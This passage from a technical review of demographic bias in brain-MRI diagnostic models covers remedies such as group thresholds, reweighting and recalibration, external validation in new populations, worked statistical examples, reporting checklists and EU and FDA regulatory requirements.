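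A threshold chosen from a small group is unreliable. If a team has only 30 healthy people over 80 in its validation set and chooses the score that flags three of them, the actual false-alarm rate for that age group could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 22%.

Training a separate model for each group leaves less data for each model, which is a serious drawback when one group is already rare. It can also create a new bias. Stanley and colleagues trained one model on people with the extra deformation and another on people without it. Even in the version of the data where the deformation was absent and the two groups looked alike, the models' sensitivities differed by 23 percentage points and their false-alarm rates by 19. One model was trained on a group that was 70% ill and the other on a group that was 30% ill, so they differed in how readily they classified a scan as abnormal. Balancing the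 diagnoses within each group should remove much of this gap.

A compromise is to share most of the network and give each group its own last layer. In the version that Alloula and colleagues tested, the last layer with the strongest response makes the prediction, so the clinic doesn't need to specify the patient's group.

### Whether careful training is enough

Some gaps may come from poor training, in which case the team needs none of these remedies. Wang and colleagues compared a basic neural network with a carefully trained one on measurements from brain MRI. They tested for AUC gaps by sex, age and study in Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and autism, and also by race in the first two. Seven of the 11 comparisons showed a significant gap in the basic network. After the careful preprocessing and tuning described earlier, only the comparison between studies in schizophrenia did. The autism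 data showed none, even though only 13% of the participants were women.

Careful training is cheap, but "not significant" does not mean "gone". Each test compared AUCs from only five test sets. Cohen's f measures the size of a gap relative to the random variation between test sets, and researchers conventionally call 0.4 large. Four of the ten non-significant results exceeded that:

| Disease | Trait | p-value | Cohen's f |
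|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 0.086 | 0.69 |
| Alzheimer's disease | Age | 0.379 | 0.47 |
| Schizophrenia | Age | 0.173 | 0.59 |
| Autism | Age | 0.254 | 0.51 |

For Alzheimer's disease, the measured effect of sex (f) was 1.13 before the careful training and about 40% smaller after it. The published figures are consistent with a test on ten values, five for each sex. With so few values, f would have to reach about 1.2 to be significant at the study's level of 0.01.

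A large f does not prove that the gap matters to patients, because f is also larger when the AUC varies less. If each sex's AUC varied between test sets as much as the overall AUC did, by about 0.013, an f of 0.69 would mean a gap of only about 0.016. The evidence is consistent with a small remaining gap in Alzheimer's disease. The careful training reduced the gaps, but it also lowered the network's average AUC for schizophrenia from 0.806 to 0.762, so one gap may have narrowed partly because the model got worse.

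Holm, Petersen and colleagues (2023) responded to the study in a letter, *Bias in context*. They argued that better training is unlikely to remove bias that comes from unequal representation or data quality, and that reducing one kind of inequality can increase another. They also argued that deciding which inequalities are unacceptable is an ethical decision that depends on how the model is used. Missed cases may matter most in a first screening, while false alarms matter more before an invasive procedure.

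Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2023), in *Reply to Holm et al*, agreed that no fixed metric suits every case. They said they had claimed to reduce bias, not eliminate it, and had tested several measures besides the AUC. The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Neither letter discusses the five test sets, which are the main reason to doubt that the gaps had closed.

### Closing a gap by making one group worse

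A remedy can make a model equally accurate for two groups without helping anyone. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) illustrates this with coin tosses. Suppose a model is right for 90% of women and 80% of men. If the team replaces a quarter of the women's predictions with coin tosses, the model is right for 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% of women. This closes the gap, but the model is no more accurate for men and gives 10 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 women.

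This is called levelling down, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that so many methods produce it because of mathematical convenience, not ethics or law. The paper recommends levelling up instead, for example by raising every group's cancer detection rate to match the best group's. That is the better goal, but it can cause more false alarms, as the threshold example shows.

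Du, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Fairness Biases in Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, found a mild case of levelling down in networks that rebuild full images from incomplete scan data, which allows faster scanning. They trained the networks on 132 people from OASIS-1, first chosen at random and then with equal numbers from each combination of age and sex. In a third version, they also balanced every small batch of training images. They measured image quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better.

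| Training | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 8.00 | 7.49 | 0.51 |
| Balanced training set | 8.01 | 7.51 | 0.50 |
| Balanced batches | 7.77 | 7.29 | 0.47 |

Women were the larger group in OASIS-1, and Du and colleagues note that balancing lowered the larger group's quality. Balanced batches also lowered quality for men, by 0.19, while narrowing the gap between the sexes by 0.04. Balancing had no effect on the much larger age gap, with scores of 8.7 for adults under 40 and 6.7 for those over 65. This was a mild test of balancing, since the random sample would have been only about 61% women, but the result suggests that older brains are harder to reconstruct whatever the mix.

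### Tests on brain data from 2026

Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, tried two remedies on MRI scans from 501 people with glioma, a type of brain tumour. One sampled every combination of age and sex equally often. The other added a penalty for the largest difference in error rates between groups. They applied both to the network that rebuilds the images, but not to the one that makes the diagnosis.

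The penalty reduced most of the gaps in outlining tumours, but neither remedy consistently changed the gaps in classifying them. On average, diagnostic performance fell by 2.0% with equal drawing and 2.9% with the penalty. Reconstruction had not significantly widened the gaps in the brain data, so the remedies had little to correct. Wohlrapp and colleagues conclude that teams should act on the diagnostic model first.

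Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026), in *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, tested five remedies on 757 ADNI participants, 157 with Alzheimer's disease and 600 with mild cognitive impairment. They report that the remedies reduced bias without lowering performance. But their simplest model, a logistic regression, flagged women and men at nearly the same rate before any correction (ratio 0.997, where 1 means equality; confidence interval 0.93 to 1.22). Their preferred remedy for this model changed the ratio to 1.02 and corrected the diagnoses of eight people.

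The paper also describes a change in the ratio in the data itself, from 1.167 to 0.823, as a reduction in disparity, although 0.823 is slightly further from equality in the other direction. Its most accurate model, which used trait-hiding, was the best of 100 training runs, so part of its advantage may be luck. All the models used cognitive test scores as well as brain volumes, so they are a poor guide to a network that is given only the scan.

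These experiments give no good reason to expect that a remedy will work on brain scans before it has been tested on them. More broadly, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) wrote in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* that no method for reducing bias consistently beat ordinary training.

### A decision order

The order below starts with the cheap steps that can make the expensive ones unnecessary.

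1. Check that the gap is real. Calculate its confidence interval, look for repeated participants and wrong labels, and compare patients at the same stage of disease.
2. Train the ordinary model properly. Handle missing values, tune the settings on the validation set and measure the gap again.
3. If the AUCs are similar but the error rates differ, set thresholds by group, provided that the clinic records the trait and the validation set has enough people in each group.
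4. If the trait is linked to the diagnosis in the training data but not in the clinic, reweight within each diagnosis. Check scanner and hospital before age and sex, because they may be the real cause.
5. If the group is simply rare, measure its separation from the others. Recruit if the distance clearly exceeds that of random splits and a small trial confirms that the mix matters.
6. Try hiding the trait only if reweighting fails and every combination of trait and diagnosis has a reasonable number of people.
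7. Train separate models only if each group has enough people of its own, and compare them with one model trained on everyone.

If the training set has no scans for a combination of trait and diagnosis, researchers should recruit people with that combination without trying other remedies first, and should not use the model on that group in the meantime. After each step, they should compare every group's sensitivity and specificity with their earlier values. They should set a limit in advance on how far either measure may fall for any group, and reject a remedy that exceeds it, even if the gap between groups has closed.

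## Testing the model in a new population and reporting the result

Subgroup checks on a study's own test set can miss failures in a new population, because the test participants met the same entry rules as the training participants, were scanned on the same machines and were diagnosed by the same clinicians. A model can do equally well on such participants at 65 and 85 and still fail at a hospital whose patients have had strokes or move during the scan. An external test includes these differences, but few teams run one. Menezes and colleagues found that about 4% of their 278 Alzheimer's studies, or roughly 11, tested on a truly independent group.

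### Choosing the test patients

The test hospitals should have no link to the data used for training, pretraining or harmonisation, and the team should search for repeated participants before testing. Several hospitals are better than one, because with a single site the team cannot tell whether a fault is general or comes from that site's scanner.

The test should use consecutive patients, meaning everyone doctors referred for a scan in a fixed period. Research studies often choose clear cases, so the sensitivity they report tends to be higher than it would be in a clinic, as in the earlier example of mild and moderate cases.

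Consecutive patients also have the target population's other illnesses, such as depression, small strokes or Lewy body dementia. The clinic needs to know the model's specificity among its own patients, meaning the share of those without Alzheimer's disease whom the model classifies as negative. The test set also needs enough people with and without Alzheimer's disease in each age band that the clinic treats. As calculated earlier, detecting a 13-point gap in sensitivity between two groups takes about 160 people with the disease in each.

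The doctors who make the reference diagnosis should not see the model's score, and they should use one standard for everyone, ideally with follow-up or an amyloid test. The team should finalize the model, threshold and exclusion rules before it looks at the data. It should also count the scans the software could not process. If older patients move more and the software rejects blurred scans, the published specificity will mainly reflect the older people who kept still.

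### Forecasting the result

A team can estimate part of the change before it collects any new scans. The formula for the error in a whole population, given at the start, works for specificity if the shares come from people without the disease:

expected specificity = sum over subgroups of (share of the clinic's non-ill patients × specificity in the subgroup)

In this invented example, every non-ill person is either under 70 or over 80.

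| | Under 70 | Over 80 | Overall specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity in the study | 95% | 70% | |
| Share of the test set | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 70% = 87.5% |
| Share of the clinic | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75% |

For every 200 people without the disease, the model would wrongly flag 50 at the clinic and 25 in the study. Sensitivity can be calculated the same way, using each group's share of the ill patients. The clinic can take both sets of shares from last year's final diagnoses.

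The forecast is less certain than the original result because it relies more on the smaller group. Its standard error is

√[sum over subgroups of share² × p(1 − p) / n]

where p is the specificity in a subgroup and n is the number of non-ill people who were tested in it. If the study tested 140 younger and 60 older people, the 95% interval for its own test set is 83% to 92%, while the interval for the clinic is 66% to 84%. Testing more people over 80 would narrow the clinic's interval far more than testing more people under 70.

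The forecast will be wrong if the model's performance within a subgroup changes. Suppose that many of the clinic's patients over 80 have small strokes, and the model's specificity in that age group is 55% instead of 70%. Overall specificity is then 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 55% = 63%. It has fallen by 24.5 points, 12.5 from the older mix of patients and 12 from the change among people over 80. We could not have predicted those 12 points from the study's data, because the study excluded people with small strokes.

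A forecast is useful even when an external test is certain to follow, because it lets the team split the fall in this way. If the external result matches the forecast, the model is behaving as it did before, and the clinic has to decide whether 75% is acceptable. If the result is much worse, the team should look for a new scanner, another illness or a different way of diagnosing patients.

### What has happened on transfer

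*Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia* (2023) compared ADNI with routine scans from 39 hospitals in the Paris area, where the researchers identified patients by the diagnostic codes in their records. The hospital scans varied in quality, and some showed a contrast agent, which is injected to make certain lesions visible. Both features were linked to the diagnosis in the training data, and they raised balanced accuracy by more than 17 points. Performance was considerably lower than on ADNI even with these shortcuts, and very poor once the researchers removed them. Some of the difference may come from the labels, since hospital codes are less precise than a research assessment.

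Models usually, but not always, score lower on data from outside the original dataset. *Diagnostic and prognostic multimodal prediction models in Alzheimer's disease* reviewed 11 studies with an external test, and eight reported a lower AUC on that test. In *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI*, a network that predicted sex had an AUC of 1.00 in UK Biobank and 0.85 to 0.91 in three other collections. Wrong diagnoses cannot explain this drop because the network predicted sex, so differences in the scans or the people are the likely cause.

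Two studies from 2026 tested Alzheimer's models on OASIS-3 and found changes in performance in opposite directions. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2026) trained several models on ADNI. Their AUCs were 0.913 to 0.935 on the ADNI test set, 0.901 to 0.918 on AIBL and 0.689 to 0.719 on OASIS-3. The small drop on AIBL fits its close resemblance to ADNI. Testing on AIBL alone would have suggested that the models transferred well.

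In *AdaptAD* (2026), by contrast, every method scored higher on OASIS-3 than on ADNI. The paper warns against reading this as an improvement, because its OASIS-3 sample had many clearly normal people and only 66 with mild cognitive impairment, the hardest group to classify. The people with Alzheimer's disease also had milder cases, averaging 3.5 on a clinical severity scale, compared with 5.7 in ADNI. Errors clustered at the border between mild impairment and dementia. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable, but they show that naming an external data set reveals little without describing who was in it.

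External tests can also reveal differences between models that perform similarly on data from the same source as their training set. None of the differences in accuracy between the six tumour classifiers that Asare compared was significant on the official test set, but 12 of the 15 pairwise differences were significant on outside images. *Imaging-genetics-based dementia risk prediction using deep survival neural networks* reports the same pattern for models that predict who will develop dementia. Their scores were similar in the Dutch study that supplied the training data but significantly different on ADNI. When the results were split by age, the models generally ranked people's risk better in the younger groups. A model that used only age and sex did much worse when people were compared only within their own age group, because its overall score had partly reflected the higher risk of older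 people.

A model does not necessarily perform worse just because the new population lives far from the one it was trained on. *Deep Learning for AD Risk Screening and Progression Prediction* applied a classifier trained on North Americans to a Chinese study group and found that it still distinguished Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition well. However, the Chinese participants were carefully assessed research volunteers, so the result is weaker evidence of how the classifier would perform in an ordinary clinic.

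### Gaps that follow the scanner

A large pretrained model can be trained on more varied patients and scanners than any single research study provides. In *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe Neuro-JEPA, which they pretrained on 1.55 million routine scans from 282,693 patients. They compared its AUC across age, sex, race and scanner maker for four conditions, including dementia, and found mostly small gaps. The main exceptions were gaps between scanner makers on T2-weighted and FLAIR images, which doctors use to look for swelling and lesions. Most of the pretraining scans came from Siemens machines.

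Huang and colleagues attribute these gaps to the mix of scanners, not to a systematic failure of the model. The effect on patients at a hospital with another make of scanner is the same whatever the cause. The comparison also used patients from the New York health system that supplied the pretraining scans, so it shows how the model performs on subgroups within that system. In a separate test of transfer, the model kept most of its performance when the team trained it on the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center's data and tested it on ADNI. ADNI has confirmed that some people are in both collections, which may have made that test easier.

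On prostate MRI too, Dsouza and colleagues found that the AUC of all five models they tested was 9 to 10 points lower on GE scans than on Siemens scans. The gap shrank to 1.8 points when their own model processed only the region around the prostate. A classifier trained on a mixture of both makes did as well as one trained on the same number of Siemens scans alone, although no one has shown that the same holds for brain scans.

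*Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (2026) tested four pretrained models on 0.3 to 1.5 tesla scans of African patients with dementia or Parkinson's disease and of controls. With their internal weights frozen, the models generally did no better than a network trained from scratch on the local scans, though Neuro-JEPA did on some types of image. The study attributes this to the difference between the pretraining data and the African scans, which is plausible, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest another cause. On public, mostly Western data sets, three earlier pretrained models had average AUCs of 0.721 to 0.741, compared with 0.748 for a simple CNN trained from scratch, so those models might have shown no advantage in any population.

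*Fairboard* (2026) ran 18 tumour-outlining models on scans from 648 people with glioma and found that differences between patients explained more of the variation in the quality of the outlines than differences between models did. A hospital choosing a product may therefore learn more from testing one model on its own patients than from comparing published scores.

### When the training mix explains only part of a gap

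Li, Bzdok and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity*, tested whether changing who is in the training set can close a gap between groups. They used functional MRI to predict test scores and personality traits in 948 young adults and 5,351 children from two mostly white American datasets. They matched African American and white participants on traits such as age, gender and head movement.

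Models trained on everyone generally made larger errors for African Americans. Of the measures the models could predict at all, they predicted five of six in adults and four of ten in children significantly more accurately for white participants. The reverse was true for one of the children's measures. The team then trained separate models on only African Americans, only white Americans, and equal numbers of both. The models trained only on African Americans were the most accurate for African Americans, but their accuracy was still lower than the accuracy for white Americans.

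The training mix therefore caused part of the gap but not all of it. The rest could come from the behavioural tests, the standard brain maps used to process the scans, or social differences that matching did not capture. The models predicted behaviour in young people, and did so weakly, so the size of the gap does not carry over to dementia. But the experiment does show that a team should not promise equal performance just because it recruited more people from a group.

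### What to do after a drop

The right response depends on which measure fell.

| External result | First step | What the step cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| AUC holds, but the scores are too high or too low | Recalibrate | Improve the ranking of patients |
| AUC holds, but there are too many false alarms or missed cases | Change the threshold | Reduce both kinds of error at once |
| AUC falls | Retrain with local data | Show that the new model works at a third hospital |
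| One group or scanner does badly and data are scarce | Narrow the stated use | Help the patients who are left out |

A model is well calibrated if, among people who score 0.3, about 30% are ill. Calibration often fails when prevalence changes. All the models in *AdaptAD* overestimated impairment in OASIS-3, where 26% of people were impaired, because they came from a group in which 48% were. This hurt calibration more than it hurt the ranking. If only the prevalence has changed, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

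new odds = old odds × [new prevalence / (1 − new prevalence)] / [old prevalence / (1 − old prevalence)]

For *AdaptAD*, the multiplier is (0.26/0.74) / (0.48/0.52), or 0.38. A score of 0.60 corresponds to odds of 1.5. Multiplying by 0.38 gives odds of 0.57, which is a corrected score of 0.36. The clinic needs only an estimate of its own prevalence, and 200 consecutive patients would give that to within about six percentage points.

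The correction assumes that ill people look the same in both places. In OASIS-3 they were milder cases, so the multiplier alone would not be enough. The usual next step is to fit a line on local patients whose diagnosis is known:

log odds of disease = a + b × log odds from the model

In recalibration, a shifts all the scores, and b corrects scores that are too extreme or too cautious. If b is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order of the patients or the AUC, so it would not have raised the AUCs of about 0.7 that ADNI-trained models reached on OASIS-3. The team should check the fit on other local patients.

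Changing the threshold can have the same effect on decisions as recalibrating. With the multiplier of 0.38, a corrected threshold of 0.5 flags the same people as an uncorrected threshold of 0.72. Recalibrating is better if doctors see the score, because they may read it as a probability. One correction for everyone can still leave the age differences in error rates described earlier. Dsouza and colleagues therefore concluded that models for brain MRI need calibration that accounts for age and scanning protocol.

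Retraining can improve the ranking, but patients whose data helped to retrain the model cannot also test it. The team needs new patients, preferably people scanned later at the same hospital. The result is then weak evidence of how the model will perform at other hospitals. Training on diverse data from the start may help more. In *Deep neural networks learn general and clinically relevant representations*, Leonardsen, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a brain-age model on 53,542 scans from many sources, and it performed well on 2,553 scans from scanners not used in training.

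A team can narrow a model's use by setting an age limit, naming the supported scanners or withholding uncertain scores. *Predicting future dementia from routine clinical MRI* took the last approach with scans from Britain's National Health Service. Accuracy rose to around 80% on the roughly 35% of scans with the most confident predictions. The other 65% of patients would get no useful answer, and a team that withholds scores should describe the patients left without one. If the model gives confident scores for most 65-year-olds but few 85-year-olds, it leaves out the patients a memory clinic sees most.

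### What to report

Three sets of guidelines cover most of what a reader needs. TRIPOD+AI (2024), a checklist for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, recommends that teams compare the people in the test with those in the training data and report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging updated in 2024, calls for the characteristics of the people in each set and the level at which the sets are separate (image, scan, patient or hospital). STANDING Together (2024) recommends that those who publish a data set describe who is in it, who is missing and why, and that those who use it look for groups that the model may harm.

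For a model that reads brain scans, a report that follows all three would include:

- the target population and the conditions for use, such as an age limit
- the numbers of participants and scans in every set, by age band, sex, diagnosis and source
- the release of each public collection and how the team split it
- how the external patients entered the test, with the number excluded and the reasons
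- sensitivity, specificity, AUC and calibration in the external test, for each combination of age band and sex, with intervals and counts
- the forecast for the external test and how far the result missed it
- any change to the model or threshold after the test.

An overall figure can hide a very poor result for one group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give the lowest sensitivity that a subgroup could have:

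lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / subgroup's share

This worst-case calculation has been applied to a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%. Women averaged 47% of the patients, so the sensitivity for women could be as low as 66% if the product detected every ill man. Strictly, the calculation should use women's share of the ill patients, because sensitivity is measured only in people who are ill. If a dementia model has an overall sensitivity of 90% and people over 80 are 15% of the ill patients, the sensitivity for people over 80 could be as low as 33%. Readers can work out this worst case for any product that has only a published overall score.

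### What regulators ask for

In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative for its intended purpose. The developer must also examine the data for biases and consider the places and groups in which people will use the system. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because an outside body must certify it as a medical device. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, and from an earlier date to other high-risk systems.

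Article 10 ties representativeness to the intended purpose, so the stated use matters legally as well as clinically. For the invented training set described earlier, the suggested limit to people aged 65 and over would be easier to defend than a claim to cover all adults.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI in medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that makers show how their data represent the intended patients and give results for subgroups such as sex, age, race and ethnicity, but it is not legally binding. The FDA also lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes to a model, such as retraining, and how the maker will test them. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug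 Administration* found such plans in 28 of the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, so most makers would probably need a new review before retraining substantially on local data.

### What cleared products report

In the most detailed count of published results, Walston and colleagues found 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products on outside patients. Only 77 studies gave both the number of people and the performance for any subgroup defined by age, sex or race, with 59 doing so for sex and 40 for age. Studies of brain products reported performance by subgroup less often than average, in 10 of 117 cases. Neither newer studies nor manufacturer-funded studies were significantly more likely to include such results.

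Regulators' own summaries contain little more. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and 2023, about three quarters of them in radiology. The summaries mentioned an assessment of bias by sex for 49 devices (7%) and by age for 37 (5%). Among the devices from 2024, 73 of 168 summaries gave the sex of the people in the study, but this does not show how well the device worked for women and men. In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the 20 products it reviewed gave performance by age, sex or ethnicity.

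A lack of published results does not prove that a product is biased or that its maker never checked, because makers may send regulators analyses that the public summary leaves out. But hospitals cannot use unpublished results, and they are unlikely to find the results they need in trials. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered prospective trials for only three of 1,059 cleared radiology devices.

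Some makers do publish these figures. *Comp2Comp* (2026), open-source software for body CT that includes FDA-cleared algorithms, reports the sensitivity and specificity of its bone-density tool by sex, age, scanner maker and site. Sensitivity was lowest and specificity highest in younger patients. On Philips scanners, specificity was 69.2%, just below the study's acceptable level of 70%, which gives hospitals with those scanners reason to test the tool on their own patients before using it. For one small group of Toshiba scans, sensitivity was 50% with an interval of 1.3% to 98.7%, as one detection in two patients would give, so the tool has hardly been tested with those scanner settings.
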